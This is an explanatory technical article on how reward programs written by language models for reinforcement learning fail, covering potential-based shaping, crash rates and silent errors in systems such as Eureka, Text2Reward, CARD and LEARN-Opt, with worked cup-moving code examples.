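# How Reward Functions Written by Language Models Fail in Reinforcement Learning

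## How a language model writes a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. An engineer normally writes the function that computes the reward. Since about 2023, researchers have also had large language models write that function from a plain description of the task. This can save experts a good deal of work, but some of the generated code crashes, and some of the code that runs trains the agent to do something nobody asked for.

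### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a simulated robot hand has to move a cup to a marked spot on a table. In this example, the state, s, is the positions of the hand, the cup and the target at a given moment. The agent chooses an action, a, such as a small movement of the fingers, and the simulation moves to a new state, s′. A reward function, R, then assigns a number to that step. The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, which ends when the cup reaches the target or time runs out.

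The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward function. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The training algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), lets the agent act, compares the returns, and makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely. The reward is the agent's only source of information about the goal, so if the reward goes up when a cup falls on the floor, the agent learns to drop cups.

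The most faithful reward for the cup task would be 1 when the cup reaches the target and 0 at every other step. But an untrained agent moves more or less at random, so it almost never picks up the cup and carries it half a metre. When every attempt returns 0, the algorithm has no basis for favouring one action over another. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, using a grid puzzle in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. At the end of 3,000 training episodes, agents given only the final reward succeeded in 2.3% of attempts, compared with 100% for agents trained with a hand-written function that added bonuses along the way.

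Adding such intermediate rewards is reward shaping, and most of what language models write in this field is shaping.

### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Shaping can easily change which behaviour earns the most reward. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

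Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a small example of how adding rewards to guide an agent, known as shaping, can go wrong. Four positions lead to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for the last step, into the goal. An engineer then adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns a net 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, an agent that does this forever earns more than one that collects the 100. The paper that the slides cover, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), worked out which kind of shaping avoids this problem.

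The remedy is to give every state a potential, Φ(s), which is just a number saying how promising the state is, and to reward only the change in it:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaping term F is added to the original reward. If the four positions in the miniature have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, F still adds 3 points for a step forward, but it now takes away 3 for a step back. The two cancel, so a round trip loses 2 points overall, the same as without shaping.

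In general, the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of T steps add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because all the intermediate potentials cancel. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. The other term approaches zero as the episode gets longer if γ is below 1, or is zero if the engineer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Every policy therefore receives the same total shaping reward, so shaping does not change how the policies rank.

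Klassen's slides give the full proof, which goes through the value of single actions. Write Q*(s,a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

Q*(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q*(s′,a′) ]

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + F(s,s′) + γ max (Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

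This is the same equation for the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. If γ is 1, the proof also requires an end state with potential zero that every policy eventually reaches.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may produce a worse policy, unless one assumes more about the task. For a particular task, a wider range of changes can be harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set.

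The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not whether training will find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that in Q-learning, a standard algorithm, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at Φ. A bad potential therefore gives the agent bad initial estimates. If they are too low, the time the agent needs to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

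In practice, shaping rewards rarely follow the formula. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts rewarding the value of Φ at each step with rewarding its improvement. A hand rewarded at each step for being near the target can keep earning reward by hovering there. Reward flooding occurs when such small repeated rewards outweigh the reward for finishing. One-time bonuses are safer. Wang and colleagues point out that a single bonus for an event such as picking up the key behaves roughly like a potential that includes a record of the milestones reached so far. They offer this as intuition, not a guarantee, because the generated code ignores the discount factor and often contains other terms.

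### From a sentence to a trained policy

A reward program is code that takes what happened at a step of a task and returns a number. To get one from a language model, the researcher writes a prompt that describes the task in ordinary language and includes the reward interface, meaning the variables, fields and functions that the environment makes available to the program.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the environment to GPT-4 as Python classes with types and comments (a robot has a gripper, a cabinet has a handle, a handle has a position). The prompt also lists mathematical functions the model can use and, in some runs, includes one expert-written reward program for a similar task. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) pastes excerpts of the environment's source code into the prompt. Wang and colleagues ask Claude Haiku 4.5 for a function that receives the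 observation, the action, the original reward, a dictionary of facts such as the agent's position and what it is carrying, and a small memory that lasts for one episode, which lets the code give a bonus only once. Their prompt also asks for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5.

The language model returns code, which the pipeline loads and usually calls at least once before training. Wang and colleagues run the code on dummy inputs and, if it fails, send the error message back to the model, up to three times. The language model takes no part in the reinforcement learning that follows. The reward program runs at every step, perhaps millions of times, and the agent learns from the numbers it returns.

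After training, the results may go back to the model for another attempt. Wang and colleagues first train the agent for only 500 episodes to see what it learns from the reward function. They give the model the average reward, the success rate and a diagnosis, repeat this for up to three rounds, and then train for the full 3,000 episodes. Xie and colleagues show a person videos of the trained agent and give the model that person's comments. Both methods depend on a success metric, a separate measure of whether the agent did the task, which may be a test built into the environment or a person's judgment.

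Xie and colleagues found that reward functions written by GPT-4 trained policies about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks.

### One sound program and four faulty ones

Suppose the prompt asks for a program that gets the cup to the target. The interface offers two records, `before` and `after`, each with the positions of the hand, the cup and the target in metres, and a function `distance`. The episode ends when the cup is within 2 centimetres of the target. A sound answer would be:

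```python
def reward(before, after):
    old = distance(before.cup, before.target)
    new = distance(after.cup, after.target)
    bonus = 10.0 if new < 0.02 else 0.0
    return bonus + (old - new)
```

The term `old - new` is potential-based shaping with γ = 1 and Φ equal to minus the cup's distance from the target. If the cup starts half a metre away, shaping can add at most 0.5 over the whole episode, whatever route the cup takes, compared with 10 for success. An attempt that runs out of time breaks the condition on the end state, so it earns less than half a point for partial progress. A working program would probably also reward the hand for approaching the cup.

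**Hallucinated interface.** Now let the model write the bonus line differently:

```python
    bonus = 10.0 if after.cup_on_target else 0.0
```

A hallucinated interface is any variable, field or function that the code uses but the environment does not have, even if its name is plausible. Python loads a file that uses a missing field without an error, because it looks up the field only when it runs that line. A test call right after loading usually exposes the fault within a second. But if the line is in a branch that runs only when, for example, a cup is near its target, the test may miss it and the program may crash hours into training.

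**Unsafe code.** Either of these lines, placed just after the program computes `new`, does more damage than a wrong number:

```python
    after.cup = after.target        # moves the cup itself
    while new >= 0.02: pass         # never ends
```

Unsafe code is code whose execution does harm beyond the number it returns. If `after` is the simulator's live record and not a copy, the assignment teleports the cup to the target. The loop never ends, because it waits for a distance that cannot change while the reward program is running, so training freezes. The freeze is obvious, but the teleported cup looks like success, and a success metric that reads the same record will count it as success. To catch it, someone has to compare the simulation before and after the call, or get suspicious of an agent that is perfect from its first minute.

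**Semantic error.** Here the model has swapped two terms:

```python
    return bonus + (new - old)
```

The reversed sign is a semantic error, because the code runs but doesn't compute what its author meant. The agent now gains points for pushing the cup away. Carrying the cup to the target is still the best policy, since it earns about 9.5 points, far more than the agent could get by pushing the cup away on an ordinary table. A reversed potential is still a potential, so the theorem still applies. But an untrained agent has never received the bonus, only the small gains for moving the cup the wrong way, so it will probably learn to do that. Unless somebody tests the function on two hand-made states and checks the sign, the error shows up only after training, when the success rate is near zero.

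**Reward misspecification.** In the last version the model measures the hand:

```python
    old = distance(before.hand, before.target)
    new = distance(after.hand, after.target)
```

As designed, the program rewards the hand for getting close to the target and gives the bonus when it arrives, perhaps on the assumption that the hand would be holding the cup. This is reward misspecification, in which the reward works as designed but does not express what the task's owner wants. The trained hand goes to the target empty, which is an instance of reward hacking, or behaviour that earns high reward without achieving the task. The average reward climbs to its maximum, so the training curve looks excellent. A success metric that checks the cup would expose the failure, but a metric covers only what its author thought to check. Otherwise, a person has to watch the behaviour to notice the failure.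 When Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged simulated robot to lie down, it lay down the wrong way up, and the program changed only after a user had seen the video and said which way the body should face.

### Errors that stop the program and errors that do not

A missing field usually causes an execution error, a fault that stops the program from running. Undefined names and wrong data types also cause execution errors. These errors are easy to fix because the error message shows the faulty line and the model can try again. Xie and colleagues report that feeding error messages back to GPT-4 cut the error rate from 10% to near zero.

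The flipped sign and the empty hand are silent errors. They raise no error message and show only in the rewards or in the trained policy, so retrying on error messages doesn't fix them, and counts of working programs don't reveal them. Xie and colleagues examined 100 GPT-4 programs written without a worked example and 100 written with one, and classed 87 and 90 of them, respectively, as correct, meaning that they ran without error. Invented attributes accounted for 3 failures in the first group and 2 in the second. The count doesn't show how many of the programs classed as correct rewarded the wrong thing. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that has not yet been peer reviewed, ranks programs that run successfully but reward the wrong physical quantity as the most dangerous kind.

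The four classes overlap. If the interface is a Python dictionary and the model writes `after.get("cup_on_target", False)` for a field that doesn't exist, Python raises no error. The expression is always false, so the agent never receives the bonus, and the hallucinated interface becomes a silent error. Wang and colleagues put invented fields and misread action numbers into a single class for their audit, which makes sense if the question is whether the model understood the environment.

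It is harder to distinguish a semantic error from misspecification, because the difference depends on what the author meant. The fourth program contains a semantic error if the model wrote `hand` where it intended `cup`, but it is misspecified if the model reasoned that moving the hand would move the cup. One could ask a human author which was meant, but with a language model the only evidence is often a comment in the code. The agent learns the same behaviour in either case.

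## Eureka and the selection of reward programs by trial training

A silent error shows only in what the agent learns, so one way to look for it is to train an agent on the reward program and measure the result. Eureka, a system by Ma and colleagues, trains an agent on each of up to 400 candidate programs per task and keeps the program whose agent scores best.

### The search step by step

Let A(R) be the policy that a fixed training algorithm produces from the reward program R, and let F be the success metric, which Ma and colleagues call the fitness function. The search looks for the program that maximises

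F(A(R))

It has no access to the inner workings of F. It can only submit a trained policy and receive a number.

A script automatically extracts the source code that computes the agent's observations and puts it in the prompt to GPT-4. The prompt includes instructions to use only input variables found in that code and to write programs that return each component of the reward as well as the total. GPT-4 then writes 16 programs independently of one another. Eureka uses PPO to train one agent on each program that runs, and scores the agents with F. It adds the best program of the round and a report on its training to the prompt, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of that program. The search stops after five rounds.

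Ma and colleagues run the whole search five times from scratch, which produces the 400 programs. They then train five agents on the winning program and report the average result, so one lucky training run during the search does little to inflate the reported result.

Eureka gives GPT-4 a training report because F is a single number and does not show which part of the program to change. The report lists the value of every reward component at intervals during training, and it appears in the prompt next to the success metric. In one example, a simulated humanoid has to run as fast as possible. The program rewarded the exponential of its forward speed plus the exponential of its torso height. During training, the speed component rose from about 1 to more than 200, while the height component stayed between 3.0 and 3.3. GPT-4 wrote that the height component had little effect, scaled both exponents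 down so that speed no longer outweighed the other components, and added a penalty for energy use. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

Eureka's search requires hundreds of training runs per task. Isaac Gym, the simulator, runs on graphics processors and can make training up to a thousand times faster, but one search still took most of a day on eight A100 processors in the worst case. With a slow simulator or a real robot, this many runs would be impractical.

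### Results with GPT-4

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314). Nine of the tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, came with Isaac Gym. The other 20 came from Dexterity, a benchmark in which a pair of robot hands throws, stacks, opens or pours things. The researchers who designed the tasks had written a reward function for each. Eureka's programs matched or beat these on all 9 Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, which is 83% of the total. The abstract gives 83% as the share of tasks on which Eureka "outperforms" human experts, so the figure seems to count ties as wins.

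The other headline figure is an average improvement of 52%. It uses a scale where 0 is the score of an agent trained directly on the success metric and 1 is the score of an agent trained on the human-written reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few results were far outside that range, such as 11.98 for one program for opening a cabinet.

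The training settings favoured the human rewards, since the benchmark's developers had tuned the settings to make those rewards work. But Eureka searched through hundreds of programs using the same metric later used to compare the rewards, and the human functions in this comparison had no such search. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from the human functions on a selection of Dexterity tasks, the results beat both the human functions and Eureka's own programs. The experiment therefore supports the claim that search with a good metric improves reward programs. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 designs rewards better than an expert does, especially as the best programs of the first round were, on average, still worse than the human ones.

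Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Writing 32 programs in a single round gave worse results than writing 16 in each of two rounds, so revision helps even when the total number of programs is the same. Leaving the component values out of the training report lowered the average score on the Isaac tasks by 28.6%, with larger losses on robots that have many joints. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered the scores, but most stayed comparable with those of the human-written rewards.

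### How far sampling protects against broken code

Eureka copes with programs that crash by having others to fall back on. If each program fails independently with probability p, the probability that all K programs in a round fail is

p^K

For p = 0.7 and K = 16, this gives about 0.3%. Even if 70% of a model's reward programs were broken, the search would still have at least one working program to train with in nearly every round.

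Ma and colleagues report that, for every task, at least one of the first 16 programs ran. This is weak evidence about how often programs crash, because even if 80% of them crashed, there would be a 44% chance of the same outcome on all 29 tasks. At the 10% crash rate that Xie and colleagues measured for GPT-4, it would be practically impossible for all 16 programs to crash.

But the 16 programs are independent only for a given prompt. They all come from the same model, the same task description and the same excerpt of code, and if one of these is misleading, p is high for that particular task. An average over many tasks hides this. Suppose that a program fails with probability 0.1 on half of all tasks, and that the model misunderstands the other half every time. The average p is then 0.55, and 0.55^16 suggests that a whole round fails in about 0.007% of cases. The true rate is

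½ × 0.1^16 + ½ × 1^16 ≈ 50%

The gap remains large in less extreme cases. If the model gets the difficult half right one time in ten, a round on those tasks fails with probability 0.9^16, or 18.5%. The failure rate over all tasks is then about 9%, more than a thousand times the estimate from the average. Using the average p never overestimates the failure rate, because the average of p^K is at least the K-th power of the average p (a case of Jensen's inequality). On tasks where every sample fails (p = 1), drawing more samples does not help.

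Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, appear to have found a real case. They used a later release of Eureka with gpt-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, to write reward programs for opening a cabinet door. Ten searches produced up to 400 programs in total. Agents trained on the ten winners, under the same conditions as in the search, had the cabinet open only 1% of the time on average. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute this to a gap between the task description and the source code in the prompt. The word "door" may be part of the problem, since their metric measures how far a drawer has opened. The same wording had worked with GPT-4 in the original experiment, where this was the task with the score of 11.98. So p probably depends on the model as much as on the prompt, although the two experiments also used different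 simulators and training algorithms.

### Faults that the success metric does not measure

The p^K formula also assumes that Eureka detects failures. It detects a crash, but it catches a program that runs and rewards the wrong thing only if the trained agent gets a low score from F. The flipped sign in the cup example would be caught because it would lower the score. A fault that does not affect the score stays in the program, however many candidates Eureka trains.

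There is one in an example that Ma and colleagues print to show how well the feedback works. A robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, and GPT-4 decided to add a penalty for turning it too fast. With shorter variable names, the new term is:

```python
    if speed > 5.0:
        penalty = exp(-10.0 * (speed - 5.0))
    else:
        penalty = 0.0
```

At a speed of 5.01 the penalty is 0.90, and at a speed of 6 it is 0.00005. An agent above the threshold can therefore escape the penalty by turning the object faster, which is the opposite of what GPT-4 wrote in its explanation of the code. Despite this semantic error, the score rose from 9.29 to 10.43, so the program was an improvement by Eureka's measure. The term may have done no harm, or it may have helped for some other reason, but we can't tell which from the score. Somebody who reused the program on a fragile object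 would find that it doesn't limit speed.

A metric that leaves out part of the task causes more serious trouble. One Dexterity task asks the two hands to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. Its success metric is 1 if the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, in the simulator's units of length, and 0 otherwise, and doesn't involve water. Starting from a human-written reward with a success rate of 11%, Eureka found a program that reached 91%. This shows that the hands learned to bring the spout to the bucket. But a kettle held level in the right place would also count as a success, so only the video could show whether the hands learned to tilt it.

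Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not fully match what people want and that many open-ended tasks have no F. They tested an alternative by training the humanoid to run with a person's comments in place of F. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward program, and the person watched the result and commented in everyday language. The first agent moved forward in squat jumps. After a comment, the second alternated its legs but kept its body close to the ground, like a duck. The third hopped on one foot. F measures only the distance the humanoid covers, so it would score a fast hop as high as an equally fast run. In the fourth program, GPT-4 left out the penalty for a low torso that it had added in the third, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

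The researchers then showed two videos to 20 students who had not worked on the project. One video was of this agent, and the other was of the best agent Eureka had found with the metric. Ma and colleagues report in the first version of the paper that the agent selected by the metric was faster, at 7.53 against 5.58, but that 15 of the 20 students preferred the slower one. The sample is small. If the students had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

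People who judge a reward program by watching videos of the robot can also miss errors in the code. From the second program on, GPT-4 included a penalty for having both feet off the ground, which it calculated from positions 54 and 55 of the observation vector. According to the observation code that Ma and colleagues print for this robot, those positions contain forces on two of its joints, and the force sensor readings start at position 75. The same line adds up the values for all the robots simulated in parallel, so every robot receives the same penalty whatever its own feet are doing. The person giving feedback didn't mention either error, which is understandable because the robot in the video had begun to alternate its legs.

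Automatic selection therefore relies on F, which nothing else in Eureka checks. In all 29 tasks, F came with the benchmark, so people had written it. A larger search doesn't reduce this dependence and may make it worse, because more attempts raise the chance that some program exploits a gap in F as well as the chance that some program runs. Suppose that 1 program in 100 teaches a behaviour that gets full marks from F without doing the task. If the programs are independent, the probability of generating at least one such program is 15% in a round of 16 and 98% in a search through 400. Eureka would then select it over any program that teaches the real task but scores slightly lower.

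### Reconciling the description with the metric

Two later systems apply language models to the metric itself. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that one person may describe a task while another writes the code that tests for success, and the description and the code may not match.

Some task descriptions in the Dexterity benchmark contradict the success metrics. The description of DoorCloseOutward asks for a closed door to be opened, and the description of DoorOpenInward asks for an open door to be closed, but the metrics follow the task names. A model that took the first description literally would write the wrong reward all 16 times. Eureka still reached 96% on DoorCloseOutward in the comparison by Heng and colleagues, presumably because the task name or the feedback from the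 metric indicated that the door should be closed.

The remedy is to have GPT-4 rewrite the description in a second conversation, where it is given the original description, the success code and the environment. The rewrite follows a fixed template that covers the robots and objects involved, the goal state of each object, the starting conditions and what may happen after the goal is reached. The conversation that writes the rewards receives the new description but not the success code, so it can't simply copy the test.

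Heng and colleagues also change how GPT-4 searches for a reward observation space, which is the set of environment variables that a reward program uses and the operations it performs on them. Eureka shows GPT-4 only the best program from the previous round. The new system adds a table covering all earlier rounds, which lists how often successful programs have used each variable and how much success they had with it. The prompt encourages GPT-4 to try variables with high success and little use. GPT-4 chooses new variables in one round and looks for new ways to combine the current ones in the next.

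With the same GPT-4 version and the same number of programs as Eureka, this method did better on 9 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, equally well on 5 and slightly worse on 6. In tests on four tasks, the rewritten descriptions alone gave only a marginal gain, and adding the table made the gain more consistent. A weakness of the table is that it divides the credit for a success equally among all the variables in the program, so a variable that did nothing gets as much credit as the one that mattered.

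Reconciling a task description with its success code helps when the description is wrong, but it hides the error when the code is wrong. If GPT-4 rewrote the kettle task to match its metric, the new description might ask for the spout to be near the bucket and leave out the pouring. The description and the test would then agree, so comparing them would no longer reveal the problem.

For tasks without success code, Heng and colleagues have GPT-4 write that too, using the description and code of another task as an example. This makes the method usable on new tasks, but if GPT-4 misreads a task the same way in both the reward program and the success code, the reward program will get a high score. Heng and colleagues describe the generated success functions as expert-level, but their 20 benchmark tasks all came with success code, so the comparison with Eureka doesn't measure how good the generated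 functions are.

### Doing without a supplied metric

LEARN-Opt, which Cardenoso and Caarls published in November 2025, needs no supplied metric. The user describes the robot and its environment in ordinary language and states the objective in a sentence. The language model writes reward programs from these, without seeing any source code. The system then trains an agent on each program and records all the agent's observations and actions. Next, the model works out what good performance would look like, proposes a way to measure it, and writes code that computes the measure and ranks the agents. The system runs this analysis three times to produce three separate analysers, which choose each round's best program by majority vote.

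Cardenoso and Caarls tested this on five Isaac tasks with gpt-4.1-nano. They ran ten complete searches per task, each with five rounds of eight programs. They also ran a version of LEARN-Opt with human-written metrics in place of the analysers, to isolate the effect of the metric. The table gives the average result of the ten searches for four of the tasks, on the random seed used in the search. The results for the simulator's own rewards come from other seeds.

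| Task and measure | Simulator's own reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with supplied metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.28 | 6.27 | 8.12 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 4.14 | 4.93 | 5.33 |
| Cabinet: share of time open | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

LEARN-Opt beat Eureka on three of these tasks even though Eureka had the human-written metric. Much of this advantage probably comes from the better descriptions in LEARN-Opt's prompts, which Cardenoso and Caarls put together from published documentation and the simulator's source code. LEARN-Opt users don't need to write a metric, but they do have to write a good description.

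The last two columns show that the supplied metric gave better averages on all four tasks, by a wide margin on two. For the ant, it also reduced the standard deviation between searches from 2.40 to 0.42, so without it the analysers seem to have chosen well in some searches and badly in others.

The new source of error is the analysers' understanding of the task. Three votes help if the analysers make independent mistakes: if each is wrong 20% of the time, at least two are wrong about 10% of the time. But all three come from the same model and use the same description, and if they share a misreading, the majority will be wrong too. Cardenoso and Caarls checked how often the vote agreed with the human-written metrics on 150 sets of results. Agreement improved with the number of analysers up to three and hardly at all after that, as one would expect if the remaining mistakes were shared. Agreement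 fell when each analyser used more metrics.

The average LEARN-Opt program did worse than the simulator's own reward on random seeds that the search had not used, and Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that one has to run the search several times and take the best result. They also used human-written metrics to identify the best of their ten results. Someone without such metrics would have to choose in some other way, and the paper's best-of-ten results don't show how well that would work.

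## Reward code that uses variables and functions that do not exist

Eureka and LEARN-Opt both generate more reward programs than they need, partly because some will not run. The number that crash depends on how much of the code the language model writes and what information the prompt includes about the environment. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of programs that crashed in four systems using the same language model.

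### Crash rates in four systems

The four systems are Language to Rewards (L2R), Text2Reward, Eureka and CARD, which is Sun and colleagues' own. Each used GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, to write reward programs for 12 simulated robot manipulation tasks, six from the Meta-World benchmark and six from ManiSkill2. L2R and Text2Reward each wrote 16 programs per task. Eureka and CARD revise their programs after training, so their figures cover the first programs and the revisions. The table gives the share of programs with an execution error.

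| System | What the model writes | Meta-World | ManiSkill2 | All tasks | Best and worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2R | Settings for ready-made reward terms | 2% | 11% | 6% | 0% and 31% |
| Text2Reward | The whole function | 48% | 47% | 48% | 25% and 88% |
| Eureka | The whole function, 16 versions at a time | 24% | 10% | 17% | 5% and 32% |
| CARD | The whole function, one version at a time | 7% | 18% | 12% | 0% and 57% |

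L2R gives the model the least freedom. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, define the reward as a weighted sum of ready-made terms:

R(s,a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s,a,ψᵢ))

Here rᵢ measures how far the robot is from one part of the goal, and nᵢ turns that into a number that is never negative. Engineers write both. The language model only chooses the weight wᵢ and the parameter ψᵢ, by calling functions that the prompt lists. If h is the height of a robot's body, for example, r might be h − ψ, and the model picks the desired height ψ and how much it matters. In the cup task, the model's whole contribution might be one line:

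```python
set_distance_reward("cup", "target", weight=5.0)
```

The model has little to invent here, although it can still name an object or function that isn't on the list. On half of the tasks, none of L2R's programs crashed. Its worst result was 5 crashes out of 16, for opening a cabinet drawer.

Text2Reward has the model write the whole reward function, so any line can use a name that doesn't exist. Sun and colleagues attribute many of Text2Reward's failures to undefined variables and to code that didn't follow the function template in the prompt.

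But Eureka and CARD also have the model write the whole function, and their programs crashed much less often, so this can't be the only explanation. Part of the gap probably comes from which attempts were counted. When Eureka revises a program, the prompt contains one that has already run, and the model can copy its variable names. CARD's model can do the same because CARD keeps the whole conversation. Text2Reward's 48% covers only first attempts, while the averages for the other two systems don't separate first attempts from revisions.

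CARD's 12% average also seems to be based on very few programs. The system generates a new program after each crash, up to ten times, and needs three working programs per task: the first and two revisions. Its nonzero crash rates are 40%, 25%, 25% and 57%, which match 2, 1, 1 and 4 crashes before the third working program. If the rates were counted this way, CARD had 8 crashes in 44 programs in total, or 18%, about the same as Eureka's rate. The 12% average is lower because it weights every task equally, however many attempts the task took.

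The 48% that Sun and colleagues found for Text2Reward is far above the 10% that Xie and colleagues measured before any retries with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Sun and colleagues had to use a later version because OpenAI had withdrawn the earlier one, and they also adapted the descriptions of the environments. Either change could have raised the rate. They list Text2Reward as a system that makes a single query, so their figure apparently leaves out the retry on error messages. A crash rate therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the tasks as well as the system.

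Crash rates also vary widely between tasks. For unlocking a door, 14 of Text2Reward's 16 programs crashed. This was also Eureka's worst task, and the only Meta-World task on which CARD had any crashes, possibly because the interface in CARD's prompt gives the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal but has no field for whether a door is locked. A model writing a reward for unlocking may therefore make one up. Retrying helps much less on such a task. At Text2Reward's average crash rate, ten programs in a row would crash about 0.06% of the time, but at 14 in 16 this would happen 26% of the time. These rates are rough because 16 programs are a small sample. A measured rate of 31%, for example, is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 56%.

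### Telling the model which names exist

One remedy is to list the available variables in the prompt. *Text2Touch* (2025) describes rewards for a robot hand with touch sensors. Its environment has more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's original examples. The Text2Touch prompt replaced Eureka's generic function signature, the line that states a function's name and inputs, with one that listed every available variable and its type. According to the paper, this greatly reduced code failures and also improved the trained policies.

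Asking the model not to invent variables or attributes seems to be a weaker measure. The prompt in CARD explicitly includes this instruction, but some of CARD's programs still crashed, although not necessarily because of invented names.

A list of names doesn't help if the environment supplies its data as one long row of numbers. A program that reads the wrong position still runs, as Eureka's humanoid program did. In LEARN-Opt, Cardenoso and Caarls use one model call to map each position to its meaning from the system description, and a second to write the reward programs from that map. This should make wrong positions less likely, provided the description is right and the first call interprets it correctly. LEARN-Opt then tests whether each program runs and returns output of the right shape and type, but a program that reads the wrong position would pass both tests.

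### What ready-made terms cannot express

L2R avoids most invented names by limiting what the model can write, which also limits the rewards it can express. In their own tests with GPT-4, Yu and colleagues used L2R on 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a robot hand. It handled 90% of them, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the model combined ready-made movements. They acknowledge that the fixed terms make the system more stable but somewhat less flexible. For example, L2R can't express a reward that changes over time without a new prompt. It also needs a hand-written template of possible movements for each type of robot.

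The limits became more serious when Xie and colleagues adapted L2R to reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues had used it with a planner that works out the robot's movements while the robot is moving. The adapted version could be applied effectively to only two of the ManiSkill2 tasks. In the others, the simulator describes objects such as an office chair by many points on their surface, while L2R's terms treat an object as a single point. A free-form program can search for the nearest point on the chair. It can also use conditions to reward approaching, grasping and lifting in turn, as GPT-4's program did after GPT-4 saw an expert's program for a similar task.

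So L2R's low crash rate is partly because its programs do less. A restricted program can also reward the wrong thing even when every variable and function in it exists. Yu and colleagues tested a version of L2R without the step in which the model first describes the movement in words. When they asked for an open drawer, the model often included a reward for the drawer being open but left out one for the hand approaching the handle.

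### When a missing field raises no error

An invented field raises no error if the program looks it up in a dictionary with a default value. Suppose that the task is to lift the cup and that the dictionary contains only the positions of the hand and the cup. The model writes:

```python
def reward(before, after):
    near = 1.0 - distance(after["hand"], after["cup"])
    lift = 10.0 * after.get("cup_height", 0.0)
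    return near + lift
```

The dictionary has no entry called `cup_height`, so `get` returns 0.0 and `lift` is zero at every step. A lookup with square brackets would crash on the first call.

Only the `near` term is left in the reward. The agent learns to bring its hand to the cup and keep it there, which earns close to 1 point per step. If the field had existed, raising the cup by 20 centimetres would have earned 2 more points per step, and lifting would have been the best policy. Without it, lifting adds nothing to the reward, and longer training won't change that. If the episode ends once the cup is high enough, an agent that lifts the cup even loses the points it could have collected by waiting. The average reward still rises during training, as it did for the empty hand.

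When the missing field is a distance, a default of zero can make the agent appear to have succeeded. The condition `after.get("cup_to_target", 0.0) < 0.02` is then always true, so the agent receives the success bonus at every step, whatever it does, and learns nothing from it about where the cup should go.

A success metric would expose both of these faults, but it may miss a penalty that uses an invented field. If the program reads collision force from an entry that doesn't exist, the agent can hit other objects on the way and still score highly on a metric that checks only the cup's final position.

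Retrying on error messages could produce this kind of fault. If the error is that `cup_height` is missing, the smallest edit that removes it is to add a default value. Sun and colleagues warn more generally that a model may change a program's logic to remove an error, so CARD discards a program that crashes and has the model write a new one.

The cup program is made up, but Sun and colleagues give a real example with the same symptom, from a task in which the agent had to lift a cube by 0.2 metres. GPT-4's reward function gave the agent half a point for each step in which the gripper held the cube and one point for each step in which the cube was at the goal height. After 192,000 training steps, the agent earned an average of 77.25 points per episode for holding the cube and 0.00 for lifting it, and its success rate was 0%. It had learned to grasp the cube and leave it where it was. The height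 field existed in this program, but the agent had apparently never raised the cube far enough to earn the point.

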